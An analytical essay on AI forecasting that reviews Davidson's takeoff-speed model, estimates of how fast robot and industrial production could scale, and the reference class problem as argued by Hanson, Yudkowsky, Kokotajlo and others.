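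*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection seems right, because a technology that will later spread explosively can also start slowly. A slow start is also no evidence that an explosion is coming.

Davidson's distinction between what AI can do and what it is used for settles part of this dispute. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years. But if people keep AI under control, he expected its use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks. Besides the usual delays, he expected workers to resist being replaced and everyone to be wary of letting AI make important decisions.

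Davidson expected far fewer delays inside AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research without waiting for others to reorganise. They might even keep their best systems for research and release them only when those systems are far more capable. The forty years it took to electrify factories may therefore be a fair guide to how slowly AI will spread through cautious institutions, but they don't limit how quickly AI research can speed up. He gave a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it became capable of disempowering humanity.

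### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's model brings several of these comparisons together. Like Cotra, he assumed that enough effective compute would produce AGI, and his central requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He then estimated how much less would be enough for AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. The difference is the distance that developers have to cross during takeoff:

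takeoff time ≈ gap in effective compute ÷ speed of crossing it

The comparisons he used to estimate the gap point to very different sizes:

| Comparison | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| AGI's requirement and the AI of the time | Less than about 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | About 5 |
| Brains of different sizes | About 2 |
| Short tasks and long tasks | More than 5 |
| Davidson's overall estimate | 4, with 1 to 8 plausible |

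The ceiling of 9 comes from Davidson's judgement that 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run of the time, would not be enough for the 20% mark. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude (300 × 300 = 90,000). His figure for long tasks assumes that AI can learn a fifth of all work from examples lasting ten seconds but needs month-long examples for the rest.

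Evidence from human brains lowers the estimate. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. At that rate, a brain ten times as large, which takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, would add 120 points, and Davidson thought that would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large takes about 100 times the computation to train, so this method puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. Davidson described the extrapolation as heroic, and it also treats intelligence as a single scale. AI can be far better than people at one task and hopeless at another, so it might do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson points out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, without coming close to doing everything.

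To estimate the speed, he added up the growth in spending, in computation per dollar and in the efficiency of algorithms. Developers could gain about one order of magnitude fairly quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. He expected the other sources of growth to supply about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the remaining three orders of magnitude would take 7.5 years, which he rounded to eight. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, the same method gives two or three years.

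This leaves out any help from AI itself. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research field, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the pace. Vast numbers of AI workers on the automated half would speed up research further, until the human half became the bottleneck. If AI does a share s of the tasks, Davidson's central guess is that the initial speed-up is between 1/(1 − s) and 1/(1 − s)³. That is a factor of 1.25 to 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%.

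His full simulation included extra obstacles that lengthened the eight years to twelve, and help from AI then shortened that to five. When he varied all the uncertain inputs, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years. His median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the date Cotra's model gave with the same training requirements.

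Takeoff is much faster if AGI is easier to train. These are Davidson's own probabilities, which also take account of things the model leaves out:

| Chance that takeoff lasts less than | AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP | AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

One reason is that a low requirement leaves less room for a gap. If 10²⁷ FLOP is too little for the 20% mark and 10³¹ is enough for AGI, the gap can be at most four orders of magnitude, which is Davidson's central estimate. The other reason is that AGI would come sooner, while developers could still greatly increase their share of the world's chips. In 2023 Davidson thought they could increase it by three or four orders of magnitude, but he expected only one or two to remain by 2030.

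A rough calculation combines the two effects. In Davidson's model, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share of chips is still rising. At that rate, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take just under three years to cross. In his simulations, AI's help shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, which would reduce this to about 14 months.

His figures also show that the history of technology is weak evidence against a sudden takeoff. Without AI's help, crossing the central gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years. AI Impacts ignored any jump worth less than ten years of earlier progress, so even crossing the entire gap overnight would not count as a moderate discontinuity by its definition.

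At the slow end, Davidson found it hard to make takeoff last more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ FLOP, the amount in Cotra's long-horizon anchor. He may still have overestimated how long takeoff could last, because he assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for training AGI had doubled only every 2.5 years, while most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one or two years. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten takeoff and bring AGI forward by two to five years.

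## How do wartime factories and fast-breeding animals bound the growth of a robot industry?

Once developers have trained an AI model, they can run thousands of copies of it almost immediately. Robots take longer to produce because manufacturers have to build each one from motors, gears and metal. If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, the world would be short of them for years. Forecasters have tried to bound how fast production could catch up, using past surges in factory output and the breeding rates of animals.

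### Six production surges

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagined a leap in ability that made demand for robots nearly unlimited and money no obstacle. They looked for times when a sudden shock had forced manufacturers of complex goods to expand, and compared the yearly growth in output before and after the shock. A growth figure of 2 means that output doubled each year.

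| Case | Growth before | Growth after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.65 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

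From what they considered the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière took a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 and applied it to four-legged robots. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of these in 2025, and output was doubling every 10 months, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. The new doubling time is:

12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln(2.3 × speed-up)

A speed-up of 1.4 gives 7.1 months and a speed-up of 2.2 gives 5.1 months, which Denain and Rivière report as a range of roughly 5 to 8 months. For established products such as robotic arms and drones, which are growing more slowly, their range is 10 to 16 months.

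They trusted the trend for humanoid robots much less. Companies made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, and output was doubling every six months. Extending that trend would give about 75 million a year by 2031, even without a shock.

Synthetic rubber and drones both fall outside the range of 1.4 to 2.2. If we include them, the doubling time for four-legged robots could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.3 months. We could arguably leave out rubber because that industry started from almost nothing, but shell production was also flat before its shock, and shells fit the range. The drone figure of 32% annual growth is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's description of output rising past two million a year from small workshops.

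The wider range of growth rates produces a much wider range of output after a few years, because the differences compound. In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. Three years of growth at the faster rates gives 9 to 34 million a year by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million. With all six cases, the same calculation gives 5 to 320 million.

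The top figure is hard to take seriously because it applies the speed-up of an industry that had not been growing to one that was already growing two-and-a-half-fold a year. American tanks are a better match for four-legged robots, because tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock. That case alone implies a doubling time of six months.

### What the factories and gears allow

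Denain and Rivière also made an inside-view estimate of what robot factories would need. They started with RoboFab, a humanoid factory with 70,000 square feet of floor space and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assumed it would reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the figure for cars. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

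Those numbers are manageable, but building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

Most humanoid parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would barely affect the supply. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière's reference humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went into humanoids.

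They thought that a demand shock could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers don't need clean rooms or the extreme precision of computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding aggressively. But this multiplier is a judgement, and much of the inside view depends on it. Each robot might also need three times as many reducers if other companies copied Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators in each hand.

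| Yearly output by the end of 2030 | From the historical cases | From factories and parts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 15–60 million | 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The two ranges for humanoids overlap only at 10 million. Denain and Rivière thought 1.5 to 3 million was clearly achievable and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

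Most of the gap comes from the time it takes to build factories. If humanoid output grows at its ordinary rate during 2028, while the factories are being built, and speeds up only in the following two years, the historical range falls to between 6 and 15 million. This adjustment may be too large, since wartime manufacturers also had to build or convert factories, and their growth rates may already reflect some of that delay.

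The wartime cases show what manufacturers have achieved, which may be less than they could achieve. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract far more investment than tanks did. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which few governments would do for robots. Denain and Rivière also assumed that human engineers and workers would run the expansion, and left out robots that help to build more robots.

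### Robots that build robots

A wartime industry can grow very fast partly because it draws on a much larger economy. American manufacturers converted car factories to make military vehicles, so they didn't have to build factories first. A robot industry could also convert existing factories at first. But once it needs a large share of the world's machinery, it can't grow much faster than that machinery can reproduce itself.

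Davidson and Hadshar estimated this rate in 2025. They expected AI to begin by directing human workers, which they thought could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the work and build more robots and robot factories. The most recent doubling of the world's robots had taken six years. They used two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies, but machines were otherwise no better than today's.

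Davidson and Hadshar first compared the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers held physical capital worth about twice the value they added in a year. If all that production went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar thought that skilled AI management could make this two to four times faster. Building factories quickly costs extra, but automated factories can run day and night, so the two researchers settled on a doubling time of about a year or less.

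Their second method asked how soon a robot could pay for itself:

$40,000 a year × 3 for working around the clock × 2 for better work = $240,000 a year

The first figure is roughly what an American manual worker earns. A humanoid that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that price depends on robot makers being able to spread the cost of a factory over many years. If they had to double the number of factories every year, each factory would have only about a year to pay for itself, and hurried construction would cost more. Davidson and Hadshar raised the estimate to between one and two years, then halved it because AI would replace the human planners and managers whose pay is part of the price. They gave this method less weight than the first.

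Both methods assume that the robots' owners reinvest everything the robots produce. Davidson later acknowledged that people currently consume about 80% of output and that the doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

Davidson and Hadshar expected growth to speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. In other industries, costs typically halve after output has doubled one to five times. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Any number of doublings would take less than six years in total. The total would be under two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and under ten years if it halved after every five.

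This arithmetic sets no lower limit on the doubling time, so the limit has to come from somewhere else. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ humanoids, a billion times the number that had been built. After production had grown that much, the doubling time would be a few hours under their middle assumption and less than a second under their most aggressive one.

### Fruit flies and rats

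Davidson and Hadshar turned to animals for a more believable limit. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions a population can double in days. Rats are more capable and take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that a doubling time of days or weeks was a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

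One reader objected that the fruit fly figure should be a lower bound on the maximum speed, since flies show that something with a brain can double in days but don't rule out anything faster. Davidson accepted the point, but he didn't think the flies gave a secure lower bound either, because nobody knows whether creatures like them could rebuild an economy. He called the figure an estimate of the maximum speed that could be wrong in either direction.

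Fruit flies prove only that a small animal eating ready-made food can reproduce quickly. A self-reproducing robot industry would have to make excavators, power lines and computer chips as well as robots. Applying the fruit fly example to robots therefore requires an argument that differences in size, complexity and materials won't matter.

Larger and more sophisticated animals tend to reproduce more slowly. Another reader suggested breeding swarms of fly-sized creatures and merging them into large working bodies, much as a caterpillar's tissues reorganise into a butterfly. Davidson replied that metamorphosis changes one organism, and that combining millions would be a big jump. It was also unclear how such creatures would take instructions or adapt to different jobs.

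A better argument for small machines comes from the discussion of the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An engineer there estimated that a self-copying machine shop would take about a year to double at normal size, but only about five weeks if everything in it were five times smaller and it ran day and night with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. Many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, but some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't. The small shop would also eventually have to start building full-sized machines.

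Animals also need unusually little energy to get their materials, because they eat compounds that other organisms have already made, while industry has to extract metals from rock. One reader estimated that this difference makes producing a kilogram of machinery take about 100 times as much energy as producing a kilogram of animal. Davidson pointed to duckweed, a water plant that makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The reader replied that duckweed is very simple and takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it needs no smelting. Duckweed shows that fast growth doesn't require ready-made food, but it is weak evidence about how fast industries that smelt metal can grow.

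Others doubted that the supply of raw materials could keep up. A new mine typically takes more than a decade to plan and about another two and a half years to build. Davidson answered that an economy can double every year even if mines take three years to build, by building eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works if the economy starts enough mines in advance and has enough sites for them. The decade of exploration and planning is a more serious delay, and Davidson had assumed that human institutions would cause none of it.

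### An economy that copies itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used much more detailed data than Davidson and Hadshar, whose first method treats all of manufacturing as one machine. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) divides the American economy into 398 sectors, using government input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity, and machine makers buy steel. Other tables record how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out.

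From these figures Binder calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output. He assumed full automation but no other new technology. These are his results for factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
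| More expensive mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 26 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumed that a humanoid would cost $30,000 and replace workers paid $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with labour costs included would rise only from 11 months to about 18. Consumption has a much larger effect, and we can't determine from the tables how much people will choose to consume.

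In the economy the calculation describes, machinery would rise from 1% of output today to 17%, and consumer goods would mostly disappear. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder explains that the existing economy can't switch at once because it doesn't make enough of the equipment that makes other equipment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated that electricity generation would first double in about four years and double again in another two. Robot production would meanwhile rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

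One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, since doubling their production every year with current technology might be difficult. The reply was that how fast an economy could grow from today's stock of equipment is a different question from how fast it could grow if it were designed for growth. That clarifies what Binder calculated, but forecasting the first few years still requires knowing how fast chip production can expand.

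Binder thought one doubling a year was conservative, because existing production methods use more equipment to save labour. In 1947, a steel mill might have employed ten times as many workers as a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. If robot labour is cheap, the older method may be better. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allowed each industry to use methods suited to cheap labour, some of them decades old, and removed offices and other things that only human workers need. The doubling time fell to between four and eight months. He was confident about removing the offices, but much less so about how far engineers could replace durable equipment with cheaper, shorter-lived versions.

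To find a limit on future technology, Binder looked at energy instead of animals. A solar-powered economy can't keep doubling faster than its panels can supply the energy to make replacements and additional panels. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculated that this rules out doubling times much below 13 months with today's panels. He then designed a minimal system of thin plastic panels, batteries and power lines, built to last only a year. With transmission over 1,000 kilometres, it would take about 10 days to produce the energy used to make it. After adding factories and supply-chain delays, he got a minimum doubling time of between 10 days and a month, depending on the design.

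This claim sets a limit, which the animal comparison couldn't do, but it applies only to energy systems like the one Binder designed. He noted that some algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or carry power over long distances. He couldn't rule out doubling times of several days for microscopic machines that did all their work on the spot. He also thought robots, vehicles and chips might hold growth back more than energy would, since they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

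Binder argues that even if some jobs can't be automated, they needn't limit growth much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that those workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it where the factories are.

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's position is similar. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen. He accepts that they may be right, but considers their prediction a claim about technology, which input-output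 tables can't settle.

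## How much does the answer depend on which cases are chosen?

Robot output could double in about six months if we judge by tank factories, or in days if we judge by fruit flies. A robot industry resembles each in some ways, and no amount of data about tanks or flies would show which resemblance matters more. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we can't learn from the frequencies which class to use. John Venn discussed the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), and Hans Reichenbach returned to it in the 1940s.

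Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, borrow an example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, ten paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three were Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he paid is 1% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 90% with the scouts, and 67% with the Canadians.

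In this example, we can work out from the numbers that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one of them was both, and that can only be Alfred. This follows from how the classes overlap, not from any of the three percentages. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable data. He thought that when two classes overlap and we know nothing about the overlap, all we can do is learn more about it. For AGI, the narrowest class has only one member, and its outcome is not yet known.

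Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises even for people who don't define probability as a frequency. Davidson, for example, describes his percentages as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. But a degree of belief is a useful guide only if it responds to evidence, and how it should respond depends on how we classify the event. A theory that accepts any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem only because it doesn't help us decide what to believe. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. AGI would then have no unconditional chance of arriving by 2036, only a chance given that it is an ambitious technology, or given that it would transform society. He concedes that we still have to decide which condition to use.

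### Four classes and one date

We can measure the problem in Davidson's forecast. With one virtual success and a count that starts in 1956, his rule turns a first-trial probability of 1/X into a chance of AGI by 2036 of 16/(X + 79). These are the results for his four classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies, lower limit | At least 1/3000 | At least 0.5% |
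| Ambitious technologies, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 7.7% |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

The widest gap between figures is within a single class, the one Davidson considered most relevant, where the highest is about 24 times the lowest. The conjectures, the only class with proper data, have a single figure.

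Some of the results also contradict each other. The optimistic estimate of 12% is above the limits of 7.7% and 8.9%, so anyone who accepts either limit has to reject the estimate.

Reporting only the 6.4% would hide most of the uncertainty. More data on conjectures might move the yearly rate from 1/170 to 1/165 or 1/175, but the forecast would stay between 6.3% and 6.6%. We could know that rate precisely and still not know whether building AGI is like proving a theorem. The spread across the table is a better measure of our uncertainty, but even that is probably too narrow, because Davidson picked all four classes and put them through the same formula. He explains that he used these four because he could get meaningful limits out of them, not because they were the most relevant, and his reviewers suggested others.

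The formula also reduces disagreements among optimists. Since X can't be less than 1, no class can produce a forecast above 20%. Doubling X from 50 to 100 lowers the forecast by just over a quarter, from 12% to 9%, but doubling it from 1,500 to 3,000 cuts it almost in half. The choice of class therefore has the largest proportional effect on the forecasts of people who already think AGI is unlikely.

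### Farming, the origin of life or the apocalypse

In June 2008, Hanson argued that AI would probably be the next in the series of growth transitions that includes farming and industry. He warned readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception, partly because people like to show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky replied almost immediately with a parable in which Plato classes death with sleep and concludes that the soul survives death.

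He thought that any one of four differences would invalidate the comparison with past economies. An AI could rewrite itself entirely, think at the speed of transistors, manufacture things molecule by molecule, or build another mind with motives of its choosing. If he compared the arrival of such an AI with anything, it was with the first self-replicating molecules, and he did not derive any numbers from that comparison. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, also from June 2008, he argued that two things can share one property without sharing any other.

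Hanson replied in the comments that a similarity that looked superficial to Yudkowsky might look structural to someone who knew more social science. *Abstraction, Not Analogy* develops the point with a hammer and a mask of similar texture and colour. The resemblance doesn't help us predict how much effort it takes to carry the hammer, but it does help us predict whether the hammer would look good on a wall. So whether two things are similar depends on what we want to predict. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument that November in a debate that later became a book.

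In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called arguing over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". The blogger taw had dismissed predictions of a technological singularity because they belonged with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson's class implied a sudden jump in economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on as before end up looking foolish. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI was obviously like the origin of life, farming or the apocalypse.

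Yudkowsky accepted outside views in their original setting, provided that the new case differed from the old ones no more than they differed from each other. For example, if a student has finished the last three assignments a day or two before the deadline, the next one will probably go the same way, whatever the student's plans. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he had already reserved the term "outside view" for cases where you can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

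A reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* pointed out that the technical name for this condition is exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change anyone's probabilities. A student's homework assignments roughly meet this condition, but farming, industry and AI don't, because we wouldn't expect the same history if the steam engine had come before the plough.

Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He suggested comparing the track records of the concepts each of them used, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky granted that Hanson didn't usually try to halt debate, but thought the 2008 post had done so.

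AI fits badly with farming and industry by Yudkowsky's own test, because both changed what people did without changing the human brain, whereas AI would do the brain's work. Hanson could answer by including the earlier transitions to animal brains and to human beings, which are more like AI. His *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, leaves the count open, describing the next transition as at least the third and perhaps the fifth. But the class would then range from the first nervous systems to the steam engine, and the more its members differ, the less reason there is to expect the next transition to follow their pattern.

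Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and settle for vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast. This avoids choosing a reference class, but it gives no date, and it would be hard to judge the reasoning until the event happened.

### Whether to keep the term "outside view"

Kokotajlo thought the best response was to drop the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he guessed that only about a fifth of its uses involved a reference class. For example, he disliked it when people suspected that those around them were biased towards early dates, moved their own forecasts later by whatever amount felt right, and called this the outside view. The original research instead corrected biases by checking what had happened in similar cases. Kokotajlo was happy for people to use intuition, analogy, trends or expert opinion, as long as they named the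 method.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" and keep choosing classes that gave the answers they wanted. Kokotajlo thought that label would still help, because it prompts listeners to ask which class was chosen and why.

One later reviewer wanted to keep the term "outside view" because people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". The reviewer suggested stopping to consider a more specific phrase, which Kokotajlo called sensible, though he stood by his stronger advice. Another reader proposed saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". That seems the best of these suggestions, since it has no downside and makes clear that other classes exist.

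One of Kokotajlo's readers defended outside views by pointing to forecasting tournaments, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored people's predictions about world events. The reader observed that tournament forecasters can also put any event into many reference classes, with only intuition to help them choose. If that freedom made the method worthless, they should do badly, but the best of them do well. The reader took this as slight evidence for reference classes and accepted that the problem might be far worse on other subjects.

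Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem of choosing reference cases shrinks when someone makes many predictions of the same kind. Suppose one model gives a thousand hospital patients an average 20% chance of being readmitted, and another gives the same patients 40%. Once the hospital has seen how many come back, it will be clear that at least one model was wrong about that group, and its makers can correct it. Forecasting tournaments offer similar feedback, because a forecaster who keeps choosing bad reference classes loses points over many questions.

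Forecasts of AGI by 2036 can be checked against only one outcome. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, forecasts of 0.5% and 12% will both look reasonable, because the result would favour the lower one by a ratio of only 1.13 to 1 (99.5% against 88%). If AGI has arrived, the result would favour the higher forecast by about 24 to 1, but that evidence would come too late for the forecast to be useful.

A reference class can also help check an argument. The reader who defended the tournaments remembered people arguing that because AI had reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached insect-level power, human-level intelligence should arrive with human-level power. But Hans Moravec had made a similar claim about insects decades earlier, and in 1998 Bostrom dated insect-level AI to the 1970s. Clever people have been comparing AI systems to insects for a long time, which is a good reason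 to distrust the comparison, though it doesn't supply a better date.

### Missing failures and related cases

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster has to choose the cases in it, and successes are much easier to find than failures. Davidson's 11 ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years. If these were the only attempts, a new field would have an even chance of succeeding within 75 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. If, for every success on the list, researchers in another field had worked for at least 75 years without success, the chance of success within 75 years would fall to a quarter and the forecast to 5%. With three such failures for every success, the forecast would be 2.6%. The robot forecast has a similar gap, since its cases leave out shocks after which factories failed to raise output much.

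When a reference class is small, adding or removing one case can change the forecast considerably. Davidson's limit of 1/130 assumes that two past developments transformed work and society. If the limit is proportional to the number of such developments, counting a third would raise the highest allowed forecast from 7.7% to almost 10%, and counting only one would lower it to under 5%.

The cases may also share causes, in which case they are worth less than their number suggests. Four of the six production surges in the robot forecast come from the Second World War, and the other two from the war in Ukraine. When n cases all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent cases:

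n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation were 0.5, for example, the six surges would provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. Farming and industry aren't independent cases either, because industry grew up in societies that farming had made possible.

Finally, forecasters usually know which answer a case favours before they include it. Yudkowsky accused Hanson of this when they discussed contacting aliens. Hanson thought the record of past contacts between peoples was the obvious guide. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't extrapolate a trend from that record, which might show contacts becoming more peaceful as technology improved, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. The same history can support fear or reassurance, depending on whether the forecaster uses its average or its trend.

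Davidson acknowledges that he sometimes adjusted his inputs because the forecast they produced seemed unreasonable, hoping to bring the two into balance. This is a sensible way to make one's beliefs consistent, but it means that his forecast partly reflects what he already found plausible. Someone with different expectations could use the same reference classes and reach a different forecast.

### Making the choice less arbitrary

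Forecasters could commit to a class, and to a rule for admitting cases, before they see any results. This would work best where someone still has to collect the data. For example, a researcher who decided to follow up every goal that a particular engineering society announced in 1950 would have to count the failures. Committing early would also stop people from quietly dropping a class that gave an awkward answer. It would not ensure that the class was the right one, and it would help less with familiar classes, since everyone already knows that growth transitions suggest upheaval and failed prophecies suggest nothing will happen.

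Researchers could also weight each class by its similarity to AI. Suppose we take 1/300 for ambitious technologies, treat the upper limits of 1/100 and 1/130 as estimates, and weight the classes by how informative Davidson found them: 40% for ambitious technologies, 30% for transformative developments, 20% for technologies under development in 2020, and 10% for conjectures. The average chance of AGI by 2036 is then 6.4%. Reversing the order of the weights raises it only to 7.2%, but keeping the original weights and replacing 1/300 with Davidson's other figures for ambitious technologies gives averages from 4.9% to 9.7%. These averages are somewhat too high because they treat limits as best guesses. They still show that, for these classes, careful weighting would matter less than better data about ambitious technologies. Researchers can test on past events whether similarity ratings improve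 forecasts, but the ratings for AI remain a matter of opinion.

A third check is to leave out one case at a time. With equal weights, the four classes average 6.8%, and removing any one of them changes the average little, to between 6.1% and 7.7%. Adding taw's class of failed prophecies, at 0%, would change it more, lowering it to 5.4%. Leaving cases out can show how much a forecast depends on each included case, but not how it would change with a case that nobody considered.

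Dropping a case to see whether the forecast changes can also fail to reveal mistakes in the model. Hanson's three speed-ups give such similar forecasts that dropping one hardly matters, yet his four-mode model of the same history allowed far slower growth. When the forecast is a range, only the cases at the ends affect it. Leaving out synthetic rubber changes the fastest forecast for four-legged robots, but leaving out the fighter planes or either country's tanks does not change the range.

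*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the highest and lowest anchors in Cotra's model cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the median date.

Cotra's weights explain most of this. She puts 35% of the probability on the anchors below the medium horizon and 35% on everything above it. If we ignore the overlap between anchors, the median is in the middle of the medium-horizon distribution, and it stays there if we remove both sides. Removing only the lifetime and evolution anchors moves it to about the 42nd percentile of that distribution. Removing the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, both below the medium horizon, would move it to about the 92nd. The median is stable because Cotra happened to put equal probability on each side, and someone who put half their probability on evolution would not get the same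 result.

Exponential growth also reduces the effect of errors in the anchors, and the retrospective finds that the growth rates mattered far more than the choice of anchor. The medium-horizon requirement is roughly 12 orders of magnitude above the compute used to train GPT-3. Covering that distance takes about 30 years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but only 12 if it grows tenfold.

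The choice of anchors can change the probabilities for other dates even when the median stays the same. By 2036, developers could afford little more compute than the short-horizon anchor's median estimate, so most of the model's probability by that year comes from the lower anchors. A forecaster who kept only the middle anchor could get the same median as Cotra and still give a different probability for the next ten years.

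## Does a bracket assume that a hidden true value lies inside it?

An astronomer who says a star is between four and five light years away assumes that it has an exact distance within that range. AI forecasters, however, put brackets around four different kinds of thing, some of which may have no exact value.

Forecasters bracket several kinds of quantity. One is the date when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2041, people will be able to compare that year with the forecasts. Another is a quantity nobody will ever observe, such as the computation that transformative AI would have needed with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's constant yearly chance of success is a parameter of a model, and perhaps nothing outside the model corresponds to it. Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 is a credence, so we can ask whether it is reasonable, but it may not be an estimate of anything.

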